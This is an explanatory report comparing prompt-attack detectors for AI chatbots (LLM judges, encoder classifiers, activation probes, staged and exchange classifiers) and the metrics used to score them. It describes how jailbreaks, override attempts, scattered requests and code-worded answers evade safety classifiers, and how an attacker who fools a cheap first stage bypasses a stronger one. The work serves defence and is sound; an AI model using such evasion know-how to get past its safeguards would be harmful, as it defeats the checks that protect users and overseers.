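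Small changes to the instructions can have large effects on accuracy. Waibl and colleagues compared a minimal request to classify a prompt as harmful or not with longer, policy-style instructions. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, classified 93.9 per cent of prompts correctly with the minimal version and 86.1 per cent with a longer one. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the longer instructions raised accuracy from 74.5 to 84.5 per cent. A developer therefore has to test the instructions and the model together.

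### A test on Singapore's public-service chatbots

Le and colleagues work for GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, which runs an LLM judge in front of public-service chatbots. They hand-picked 770 harmless prompts from real traffic, deliberately including instructions that resemble attacks. They produced 159 attacks by having GPT-4o write prompts against the chatbots and revise them over several rounds. The attacks include invented emergencies, fictional framing, commands inside code, and claims to be an administrator.

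Their judge is instructed to disregard any fictional or academic framing, assign the request to a category, estimate the harm, and write a criticism of its own draft verdict before giving a final verdict with high, medium or low confidence. The software converts the verdict and confidence level into a score, from 0 for a confident "safe" to 1 for a confident "attack", and flags anything above 0.5.

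The counts in the table follow from the precision and recall that the paper reports.

| Detector | Type | Attacks caught (of 159) | False alarms (of 770) | F1 | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | encoder | 25 | 37 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| ProtectAI | encoder | 63 | 133 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6 billion) | safety model | 86 | 74 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | safety model | 117 | 15 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
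| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | judge | 129 | 29 | 0.81 | 1.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | judge | 143 | 42 | 0.83 | 1.85 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | judge | 138 | 30 | 0.84 | 1.52 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | judge | 146 | 37 | 0.85 | 2.02 |
| GPT-5 mini | judge | 132 | 15 | 0.86 | 2.67 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | judge | 142 | 28 | 0.86 | 5.88 |
| GPT-5.1 | judge | 125 | 3 | 0.87 | 4.04 |

GPT-5.1 has the highest F1 because it raised only three false alarms, although it missed 34 attacks. Gemini 3 Flash missed only 13 but raised 37 false alarms. GovTech uses Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which is faster than either. The table leaves out a commercial Amazon service whose reported precision implies that it flagged 767 of the 770 harmless prompts, which looks more like a set-up fault than a fair measurement.

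The judges did much better than the encoders, but the definition of an attack favoured them. Le and colleagues both built the dataset and wrote the judge's instructions, and they count requests for detailed harmful methods as attacks. One of their published attacks is a question about how communities can organise against government policies they object to. It does not try to override anything, so Prompt Guard would be right to pass it under Meta's definition. In one of the harmless examples, a user orders the bot to change its system prompt so that all answers are short, which Prompt Guard could reasonably flag as an attempt to override instructions. The study shows that a judge can apply GovTech's policy to GovTech's traffic, but not that an encoder trained on the same labels would fail.

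This judge might flag the supplier's trainer too. Its instructions treat a question about how phishing works as an attack but allow one about how to identify phishing emails, because "identify" signals a protective purpose. Prompt E asks how override attacks work. A judge that applied the same distinction could flag it, but allow it if the trainer added that staff need to recognise such attacks, and an attacker could add the same words.

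Le and colleagues tried two ways to improve on single judges. Letting the models reason internally before answering lowered F1 for every model tested, while combining judges had mixed results. To combine them, the researchers compared a weighted sum of the judges' scores with a threshold. They chose the weights and thresholds on four fifths of the data and tested them on the rest, repeating this until each fifth had served once as the test set.

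| Number of judges | Combinations tested | Better than the best smaller combination | Highest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | | 0.880 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 0.896 |
| 3 | 10 | 2 | 0.901 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.899 |

The best trio of judges was GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Its lead over GPT-5.1 alone was about two points of F1, which is small for a test with 159 attacks. The judges run in parallel, so the customer would wait about six seconds for the slowest. Le and colleagues recommend the pair of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini for labelling prompts offline.

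### BELLS and the "bitter lesson"

The Singapore results fit *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025), which argues that a language model's general ability matters more for detection than specialised training. The title refers to an idea in AI research that general methods which use more computing power tend to overtake specialised ones.

Their benchmark, BELLS, has 990 plain prompts, with 330 at each of three levels of harmfulness: benign, borderline and harmful. A question about a snake bite is benign, a request for a free copy of commercial software is borderline, and a question about secretly tracking someone is harmful. The researchers then turned plain prompts into more than 5,000 jailbreaks of three families:

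- **Syntactic** attacks change the form of the text, for example by encoding it.
- **Narrative** attacks put the request inside a role-play or story template.
- **Generative** attacks come from a language model that revises a request over several rounds.

They tested five specialised products and six general models. The general models received only a short instruction to answer 1 for harmful or 0 for benign. The overall score gives half its weight to avoiding false alarms:

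BELLS score = ¼ × (jailbreaks detected) + ¼ × (plain harmful prompts detected) + ½ × (1 − false-positive rate)

The headings for the two detection rates in the paper's summary table appear to be swapped, since they conflict with the more detailed results. The table below shows selected systems with the headings corrected.

| System | Type | Jailbreaks detected | Plain harmful prompts detected | False-positive rate | BELLS score |
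|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | general | 86.8% | 86.6% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | general | 89.6% | 78.6% | 6.2% | 0.890 |
| NeMo | specialised | 79.5% | 86.2% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
| Lakera | specialised | 77.8% | 66.5% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
| LLM Guard | specialised | 79.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
| Prompt Guard | specialised | 54.5% | 4.9% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

All six general models scored higher than all five products. The best product, NeMo, was itself a general model (GPT-3.5) with elaborate instructions.

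However, much of the gap comes from the choice of test. GPT-4 leads LLM Guard by 0.226 points, and 0.216 of those come from plain harmful prompts, such as a direct question about how to make a bomb. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard aren't built to flag such questions. On jailbreaks, GPT-4 leads LLM Guard by only seven percentage points. Mariaccia and colleagues defend the test by arguing that a real filter has to deal with both kinds of prompt. That is a good reason not to rely on Prompt Guard alone, but it doesn't show that specialised training makes a detector worse.

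The labels may also favour GPT-4, which first drafted them before human reviewers checked the harmful and borderline prompts. The specialised products had a more serious weakness in recognising unfamiliar forms. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard caught some elaborate jailbreaks but failed on simple encodings.

The study also gives a reason to run a judge separately from the model that answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30 per cent of the prompts that it classified as harmful when asked to judge them, and Mistral Large answered more than half.

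### Evidence from 2026

BELLS-O, the successor to BELLS, supports only part of the conclusion. Mariaccia worked on both. Waibl and colleagues write that the BELLS-O results "refine rather than confirm" the bitter lesson. They separately tested three tasks that BELLS had combined or left out. The table gives a leading system of each type, with its false-positive rate in brackets.

| Task | Specialised system | General model |
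|---|---|---|
| Outright harmful requests | Qwen3Guard: 94.9% (0.0%) | gpt-oss-120b: 93.5% (0.3%) |
| Jailbreaks | Lakera Guard: 95.3% (81.9%) | GPT-5.2: 90.5% (15.9%) |
| Prompt injections | PIGuard: 92.1% (0.3%) | gpt-oss-120b: 69.2% (2.6%) |

On outright requests, the difference between the specialised system and the general one isn't statistically significant, but the specialised one is nearly four times as fast. General models do better on jailbreaks because the specialised detectors flag so many harmless prompts. On prompt injections, PIGuard detects far more attacks than any general model and raises few false alarms.

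Definitions again explain part of these results, because in both tests the systems that did worse had been built or instructed to look for something other than what the test measured. In the jailbreak test, a harmless request inside a jailbreak template counts as harmless, so a detector that flags the template makes an error, though it could be correct under the definition in PIDS-Bench. In the injection test, the general models had instructions to look for harm, but many injections contain no harmful request. Waibl and colleagues acknowledge that different instructions might narrow the gap.

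BELLS-O also compared older or smaller models with newer or larger ones from the same developers. In five of six pairs, the more capable model improved mainly by raising fewer false alarms, which suggests that general ability is not the main factor in how many attacks a model misses. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, flagged 14.4 per cent of harmless prompts in the jailbreak test, compared with 25.6 per cent for version 4.5, but detected almost the same share of attacks.

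Two further studies cover instructions hidden in data, so they are only indirect evidence about what users type. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) gave judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters the user's request and the output of a software tool. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the judges detected between 54 and 78 per cent of injections, fewer than the best specialised detectors did. These judges were small and used only one version of their instructions. In contrast, *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) found language models effective at detecting injections in legal contracts.

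A general model therefore seems the better choice when the detector has to recognise harmful intent that is disguised in an unfamiliar way. For override attempts like prompt B, the evidence from 2026 gives the supplier no clear reason to prefer a general model, which also costs more to run. At the prices in BELLS-O, checking 100,000 prompts a day would cost about $105 with GPT-5.2 and $2 with the smaller Prompt Guard 2. The supplier could probably afford either, but GPT-5.2 would add 1.25 seconds to every customer's wait, compared with about 0.03 for Prompt Guard 2.

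## Detectors that read the model's internal activations, and detectors run in stages

A judge such as GPT-5.2 repeats much of the work of the model that answers the customer, because both have to process the whole prompt. A probe avoids this repetition because it is a small classifier that calculates a score from numbers the answering model has already computed.

### How a linear probe works

A language model passes a prompt through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers, called activations, and the next layer updates that list using the lists of earlier tokens.

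Fomin built a probe for Llama 3.1 8B, an open Meta model with 8 billion parameters. It scores a prompt in four steps:

1. The software puts the prompt into the model's chat format and runs the model.
2. At the last layer, it copies the 4,096 numbers that belong to the marker at the end of the user's message.
3. It multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results.
4. It converts the total into a score between 0 and 1.

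*z* = *b* + *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*₄₀₉₆*h*₄₀₉₆

This is the logistic regression formula from the word-weight model, with activations (*h*) in place of words, and the conversion to a score is the same. The probe uses the end of the message because a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last position can reflect the whole prompt. To train the probe, a developer runs labelled prompts through the model, saves the activations and fits the probe's weights without changing the model.

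The word-weight model scored prompts B and E almost equally because they share most of their important words. Their activations probably differ more, since a model has to distinguish an order from a question to answer either one well. Suppose a tiny model has three activations, and a probe trained on them has the weights 2.0, −1.5 and 0.5 and a starting value of −1.0. If prompt B's activations are 1.2, −0.4 and 0.9, its total is 2.45 and its score is 0.92. If prompt E's are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.7, its total is −1.25 and its score is 0.22. These numbers are invented, and a real probe may separate the two prompts less well.

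The activations also depend on the system prompt, which comes earlier in the same sequence. A probe could therefore learn that a question about refund rules is routine for one operator and suspicious for another. A detector that reads only the user prompt cannot make this distinction. The probe would need training examples with many different system prompts.

A probe adds very little computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe on all 46 layers of a model, with 4,096 numbers per layer, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

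But the developer needs access to the model's activations, and companies that rent out closed models usually return only text. A developer who rents a model could run a small open model alongside it and probe that one, as Fomin suggests, but paying for the second model's computation would remove much of the saving.

A developer also has to choose which layer and token the probe reads. None of the combinations Fomin tried worked best in every case. At the last layer, moving the probe from the end of the user's message to the final token before the answer raised recall on one set of harmful requests from 43 to 65 per cent. On a set of attacks hidden in emails, the same change cut recall from 71 to 29 per cent.

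### A probe compared with three other detectors

Fomin compared the probe with Prompt Guard 2, Llama Guard 3 and an LLM judge on about 105,000 prompts, 47 per cent of them malicious. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, the model whose activations the probe read. For each dataset tested, Fomin trained the probe without that dataset.

The table gives each detector's recall by type of attack. The probe is listed below each of the other detectors, with its threshold set to match that detector's false-positive rate on harmless prompts. "Indirect injections" are instructions planted in emails and other data rather than typed by the user.

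| Detector | False-positive rate | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injections | Extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.4% | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 100.0% |
| Probe | 0.4% | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 11.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 15.2% |
| Probe | 3.0% | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 54.1% |
| LLM judge | 4.4% | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% | 31.8% |
| Probe | 4.4% | 67.0% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 63.4% |

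At a false-positive rate of 0.4 per cent, Prompt Guard 2 detected more than twice as many jailbreaks as the probe. It also detected more indirect injections, although Fomin claims the opposite when summarising the paper's contributions. The probe did better when Fomin allowed more false alarms. At its default threshold of 0.5, the probe detected 71.2 per cent of jailbreaks but flagged 6.8 per cent of harmless prompts. Over 60 per cent of those false alarms were Enron emails, so the rate might be lower on a customer website.

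The judge and the probe detected about the same share of jailbreaks, but the judge was much better at recognising harmful requests, while the probe was much better at recognising extraction. Since both used the same model, these differences come from how each used it and from the probe's training on labelled attacks.

Prompt Guard 2's perfect result on extraction is less impressive than it looks. Nearly all the extraction prompts came from the Mosscap password game and shared one system prompt about protecting a password. Fomin joined that system prompt to each user message before passing the text to Prompt Guard 2, so the detector may have reacted to the system prompt. It flagged every Mosscap prompt, including the greetings. The benchmark has no separate set of harmless prompts with that system prompt, so it cannot show whether Prompt Guard 2 would pass any. The result is weak evidence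 of how Prompt Guard 2 would handle prompt C on the supplier's website.

### The wording of a judge's instructions

The judge's low recall on indirect injection depended heavily on its instructions. Fomin tested four versions of the instructions with the same model on 10,054 prompts, a mix of indirect injections and harmless text.

| Instructions to the judge | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
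| Basic request for a verdict | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Names indirect injection as a target | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Includes three worked examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Tells the model to act as a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

Naming the attack doubled the judge's recall and reduced its false alarms. The "security analyst" version mainly made the judge flag more prompts, including 40.6 per cent of the harmless ones in one collection of ordinary instructions. In a fifth version, the judge had to reason first, but on the attacks its output was always cut short before it reached a usable verdict.

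A study that tests only one version of the instructions could therefore report that the same judge misses nearly all of these attacks or almost none, depending on the version. Larger models may be less sensitive to wording, though the BELLS-O results for GPT-5.2 and Claude suggest that it still affects them. Each version of this judge gave only a yes-or-no verdict, so Fomin could change the balance between missed attacks and false alarms only by rewriting the instructions. A probe is easier to adjust because the developer can move its threshold in small steps.

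### Google's probes and the problem of long prompts

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind work that informed the probes now running on Google's Gemini models. These probes look for requests that would help with cyberattacks, and the study covers only the model's inputs.

Many probes combine information from every token. The simplest way is to average, but this works badly if the attack is a small part of a long prompt. If 20 tokens in a 1,000-token prompt each score 0.90 and the rest score 0.05, the average is only 0.067.

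An alternative is an exponential moving average, which gives recent tokens the most weight. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, update it after each token and use the highest value it reaches as the prompt's score:

new average = 0.5 × current token's score + 0.5 × previous average

In the example, the moving average climbs to almost 0.90 if the 20 tokens are next to each other. But a long harmless prompt has more places where the average could rise by chance.

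Kramár and colleagues found both problems when they trained probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. Their preferred design first passes the activations through a small neural network. It then calculates a weighted average over every run of ten tokens, with weights that depend on the activations, and uses the highest average. This probe is no longer linear, but it still takes very little compute to run.

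| Detector | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Benign lookalikes flagged | Attacks rewritten as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, simple average | 0.5% | 99.1% | 11.4% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 16.8% | 14.2% |
| Google's preferred probe | 1.2% | 3.0% | 6.7% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.7% | 6.1% | 14.1% | 20.7% |

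The preferred probe handled long prompts well without being trained on any. Training on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much. When another model had rewritten attacks as stories, the preferred probe missed twice as many as the judge did.

On the paper's overall measure, the probe's error was still close to the judge's, at 2.6 per cent compared with 2.0 per cent. That measure weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. This weighting makes sense for a service where nearly every prompt is harmless, but it can hide a high rate of missed attacks.

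### Running a cheap detector before an expensive one

The supplier doesn't have to choose between a cheap detector and an accurate one. It can run the cheap one on every prompt and send only the suspicious prompts to the other. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues calculate the cost as follows:

total cost = cost of first stage + *f* × cost of second stage

Here *f* is the share of prompts that the first stage forwards, and both costs are for checking all the traffic. At the prices given earlier, checking 100,000 prompts a day costs about $2 with the smaller Prompt Guard 2 and $105 with GPT-5.2. If Prompt Guard 2 forwards 5 per cent of prompts, the supplier pays:

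$2 + 0.05 × $105 = $7.25

This is 7 per cent of the cost of using GPT-5.2 for everything. About 95,000 customers wait 0.03 seconds for the check, and the other 5,000 wait about 1.28 seconds. If the first stage forwarded 30 per cent of prompts, the cost would rise to $33.50.

Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because it doesn't block anyone. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 prompts are attacks, and the first stage forwards 950 of them along with 4,050 harmless prompts. The second stage then flags 90 per cent of the attacks it receives and 10 per cent of the harmless prompts. The 10 per cent rate is high because the first stage forwards the harmless prompts that look most like attacks.

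| | Attacks | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Arrive | 1,000 | 99,000 |
| Forwarded by the first stage | 950 | 4,050 |
| Flagged by the second stage | 855 | 405 |

The combined system has a recall of 85.5 per cent and a false-positive rate of 0.4 per cent. The first stage alone would have blocked ten times as many harmless users.

However, the second stage never receives the 50 attacks that the first stage passed, so a better second stage could not catch them. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that this matters more when attackers adapt. Someone who learns to make the weak detector score a prompt as clearly harmless also evades the strong one. On fixed test data, two stages sometimes did slightly better than the strongest classifier alone, because the first stage removed some of that classifier's false alarms. That advantage may disappear against people who target the first stage.

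The first stage can also make some decisions itself. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. The system passes a prompt if the probe's score is at or below the lower one, flags it if the score reaches the upper one, and sends anything in between to a language model. When about 8 per cent of prompts went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combined system had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. With an upper threshold, the probe's confident false alarms affect customers without being checked by the language model, so a developer should set it very high.

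### Judging the prompt and the answer together

Anthropic uses staged detection to protect its Claude models from people seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, which used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what the model may help with. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for instance, but not with making certain banned chemicals.

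According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, this version reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86 to 4.4 per cent. It also increased computing costs by 23.7 per cent and the refusal rate for harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

Further testing revealed two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter pieces of a harmful request through harmless text so that the prompt classifier did not flag it. They could also get the model to disguise its answer, for example by using innocent names for dangerous substances. A classifier that processes only the answer may not detect the harm, because the names are explained in the prompt.

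The successor therefore uses an "exchange classifier". It checks the prompt first, then checks the answer together with the prompt, in small batches as the model generates it. A request split into scattered pieces often becomes recognisable once the model starts to combine them.

The supplier has a similar problem with its discount limit. If a user gets the assistant to use a code word for the limit, the answer may look harmless by itself, but a detector that also reads the prompt has the information needed to decode it.

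Attacks that evaded separate classifiers also made the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues applied two such attacks to Claude Opus 4 and tested it on difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2 per cent to 49 per cent under one attack and 32.3 per cent under the other. The size of the loss varied a lot, so future attacks might do less damage.

### Constitutional Classifiers++ in production

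Anthropic's exchange classifier read answers with a larger model than the previous system used, and the safeguards needed 50 per cent more compute. The researchers first reduced this by adding a smaller classifier, about a third of the size, which forwarded about 10 per cent of traffic to the main one. If running the main classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the two stages together take 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, and the first stage accounts for 77 per cent of that. Any further large saving had to come from the first stage, so they replaced it with a linear probe.

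The probe reads activations from every layer of the answering model and updates its score throughout the answer. The running score makes the probe harder to train, because each training label covers a whole exchange. An answer may begin with several harmless sentences before it becomes dangerous, and ordinary training would push the probe to score those sentences as harmful too.

The researchers made two changes. They averaged each token's total, *z*, with those of the 15 tokens before it, so that a single odd token could not trigger an alarm. They then gave each position *t* a share of the training loss that depends on this average, *z̄*:

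weight at position *t* = e^(*z̄*ₜ) / (sum of e^(*z̄*) over all positions)

If one position has an average of −3 and another has 2, the first gets less than 1 per cent of the weight. The probe can therefore score the harmless opening of a harmful exchange as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the formula still gives the highest scores most of the weight, so training strongly discourages confident false alarms.

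On about 7,000 recorded attack attempts, the probe did almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but the probe raised more false alarms on harmless scientific requests. The two made different mistakes, and combining them worked better than using either alone.

The production system therefore keeps the probe's result in the second stage. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the software sends the exchange to the Haiku classifier and combines the two totals:

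*z* (final) = 0.55 × *z* (probe) + 0.45 × *z* (classifier)

If the probe's total is 2 and the classifier's is −3, the final total is −0.25, or a score of 0.44. So, depending on the threshold, a low total from the classifier can outweigh a moderately high one from the probe.

Anthropic ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, without acting on its decisions. The probe forwarded about 5.5 per cent of traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05 per cent of queries. Since the probe uses almost no computation, the system's total was about 0.055 on the scale above, roughly an eighth of the earlier two-stage system's. Anthropic estimates that applying the system to Claude Opus 4 traffic adds about 1 per cent to the computation.

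To test the safeguards, Anthropic offered people up to $35,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. Anthropic counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The table compares four versions of the system and shows the computation each one uses relative to the first.

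| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is large and easy to explain. The evidence for better security is weaker because the counts are small. At the earlier two-stage system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities, so finding only one could easily be luck. Even the oldest system's rate would have produced only 3.7. Anthropic also changed the rewards and some of the questions between rounds, which makes the rounds harder to compare.

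As of January 2026, nobody had found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts. Participants in the reward programme also found none for the earlier two-stage system, but experts outside the programme found one with considerable effort and automated tools.

Anthropic describes the refusal rate as an 87 per cent drop from the 0.38 per cent of the 2025 version. In the table, Anthropic's later implementation of the 2025 design refused 0.073 per cent of queries, and the drop from that rate is about a third. The latest system also refuses slightly more than the two versions before it. All these rates are for a narrow subject that few people ask about. A detector for override attempts would probably refuse more harmless prompts, because customers mention rules and instructions far more often than they mention nerve agents.

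Anthropic argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's activations than its answers. But Kramár and colleagues report that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found that a probe that blocked most of the plainly harmful prompts could fail completely against an adaptive attacker.

The supplier could build a simpler version with Prompt Guard 2 as the first stage and a judge that reads both the prompt and the answer as the second. But if the assistant leaked the discount limit while answering prompt A, the first stage would have passed the prompt, so the judge would never receive the answer. To catch that leak, the supplier would need a first stage that also checks answers, as Anthropic's probe does.

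## How detectors are scored, and why high scores mislead

The supplier's developer will probably choose between these detectors by their published scores. Many of those scores come from tests where about half the prompts are attacks and the detector was trained on prompts from the same sources. Attacks on the supplier's website will be rarer and less similar to the training prompts, and some attackers will try again after failing.

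### F1

A developer can calculate F1, the measure that joins precision and recall, directly from the counts:

F1 = 2 × attacks flagged / (2 × attacks flagged + false alarms + attacks missed)

Suppose a detector has a recall of 95 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, and a tester gives it 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts. It flags 950 attacks, misses 50 and raises 10 false alarms. Its F1 is 1,900 / 1,960, or about 0.97.

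F1 summarises how well a detector balances missed attacks against false alarms at one threshold and on one mix of prompts. If the tester changes the threshold or the mix, F1 changes, so a published F1 is hard to interpret without knowing both.

### The ROC curve and its area

A ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The supplier's six prompts, with the invented scores from the first example, give a very short curve. At a threshold of 0.95, the detector catches one of the two attacks and flags none of the four harmless prompts. At 0.92, it still catches only one attack but also flags the trainer's prompt, E, which is harmless. At 0.80, it catches both attacks, and E is still the only false alarm.

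The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. The six prompts make eight pairs of one attack and one harmless prompt. The attack scores higher in every pair except C (0.90) against E (0.93), so the area is 7/8, or 0.875. A perfect detector has an area of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

Developers can use the area under the ROC curve to compare detectors before choosing a threshold, and it doesn't depend on how common attacks are. But it gives equal weight to every false-positive rate, including rates that no operator would accept. Rates between 0 and 1 per cent take up only a hundredth of the graph's width, so a detector could miss every attack in that range, catch every attack beyond it, and still have an area of 0.99.

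### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

A tester can avoid this problem by first choosing an acceptable false-positive rate, then setting the threshold to match and reporting the recall. Meta did this for Prompt Guard 2, reporting a recall of 97.5 per cent at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent.

| Measure | Question it answers | Changes with the base rate |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | How well does the detector balance misses and false alarms at this threshold, on this mix of prompts? | yes |
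| ROC area | How often does an attack score higher than a harmless prompt? | no |
| Recall at a fixed false-positive rate | If the operator accepts this rate of false alarms, what share of attacks does the detector catch? | no |

The last measure most closely matches the supplier's decision, but the supplier still has to choose an acceptable rate. Researchers often choose one per cent, which sounds strict.

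### A thousand attacks in a million prompts

Suppose the assistant receives a million prompts and 1,000 of them are attacks. The detector with an F1 of 0.97 flags 950 of the attacks. It also flags 1 per cent of the 999,000 harmless prompts, which is 9,990 false alarms.

precision = 950 / (950 + 9,990) = 8.7 per cent

More than nine in ten of the blocked prompts come from people who did nothing wrong. The detector is the same as before, but its F1 on this traffic is 0.16. If an employee needs a minute to review each flagged prompt, reviewing all 10,940 takes 182 hours.

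With a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent and the same recall, there would be 999 false alarms, and precision would be about 49 per cent. The general formula is:

precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

The table applies it to a detector with 95 per cent recall.

| Base rate | Precision at a 1% false-positive rate | Precision at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
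|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 91% | 99% |
| 1% | 49% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 8.7% | 49% |

When attacks are rare, about half of a detector's flags are correct if its false-positive rate is roughly the base rate multiplied by its recall. An operator that expects one attack in a thousand prompts therefore needs a false-positive rate near 0.1 per cent for even half the flags to be correct.

### PromptShield and very low false-positive rates

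A classifier normally chooses whichever label it gives the higher probability, which treats a false alarm and a missed attack as equally bad. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is a poor rule for detectors in general when nearly all inputs are harmless. The problem is worse for a company that runs one detector in front of a model for all its customers, because much of its traffic is ordinary chat.

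Meta reported that its original Prompt Guard caught 71 per cent of attacks in Meta's own data at a false-positive rate of about 1 per cent. On a benchmark built by other researchers, it caught 22.8 per cent of attacks and flagged 2.9 per cent of harmless inputs at the default threshold of 0.5. Reducing the false-positive rate to about 1 per cent on that benchmark meant raising the threshold to 0.99988, which lowered recall to 12.8 per cent.

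Part of that difference may come from definitions. Jacob and colleagues focused mainly on instructions placed inside the data an application processes, and they used Prompt Guard's "jailbreak" score because Meta's developers told them it was closest to their definition. They also counted all ordinary chat as harmless, reasoning that prompt injection requires an application to subvert. Their recall figures are therefore weak evidence of how well a detector would catch prompt B, which a customer types.

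The benchmark is more useful for comparing the measures themselves. The researchers fine-tuned several base models on the same training data, and the table shows four of them alongside two existing detectors.

| Detector | ROC area | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptShield, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 94.8% | 65.3% |
| PromptShield, FLAN-T5-large | 0.985 | 55.6% | 40.6% |
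| PromptShield, DeBERTa | 0.976 | 43.2% | 31.5% |
| PromptShield, FLAN-T5-base | 0.971 | 70.7% | 34.7% |
| Prompt Guard (first version) | 0.874 | 12.8% | 9.4% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 6.6% |

A developer who chooses a detector by area under the curve could easily pick the wrong one. The Llama and DeBERTa versions differ by only 0.022 in area, but at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent the Llama version catches more than twice as many attacks. FLAN-T5-base has a smaller area than DeBERTa but a much higher recall. Prompt Guard has a larger area than InjecGuard, but it catches fewer attacks at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent and more at 0.1 per cent.

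Lower false-positive rates also cost recall, which the calculation with a million prompts left out. Applying the Llama version's results to the same traffic gives:

| False-positive rate | Attacks caught (of 1,000) | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 948 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.5% | 878 | 4,995 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 653 | 999 | 40% |
| 0.05% | 475 | about 500 | 49% |

When the best detector in the study is set strictly enough that half its flags are correct, it misses more than half the attacks. The supplier could accept more false alarms from a first stage of screening, but hardly from a detector that turns customers away.

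Very low false-alarm rates are also hard to measure. The test set had about 24,000 inputs, so even if all of them had been harmless, a rate of 0.05 per cent would mean only 12 false alarms. A tester who sees no false alarms in 3,000 harmless prompts can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 0.1 per cent. A few hundred harmless prompts are too few to confirm a rate that low.

### Choosing the threshold in advance

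Jacob and colleagues set their thresholds on the same data they used for the final scores. They acknowledge that an operator can't do this and say they should have used separate validation data. An operator has to choose the threshold before the traffic arrives, and the actual false-positive rate may differ from the one it aimed for. Their detector, for example, flagged 1.6 per cent of harmless chat at a threshold set to flag 1 per cent of harmless application data.

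In *Gate AI*, a vendor's evaluation of its own detector, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) criticise published tests that choose a new threshold for each dataset or don't disclose the threshold's false-positive rate. They apply one threshold to all 16 of their benchmarks. In Fomin's study of probes, the best threshold varied from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets, so a tester who used the best one each time would report results that no single setting could achieve. A high F1 on one set of prompts also doesn't reliably predict a low false-positive rate on another. Shire and Kim report that a detector with an F1 above 0.98 on held-out data still blocked about a third of the harmless security-related prompts they took from outside sources.

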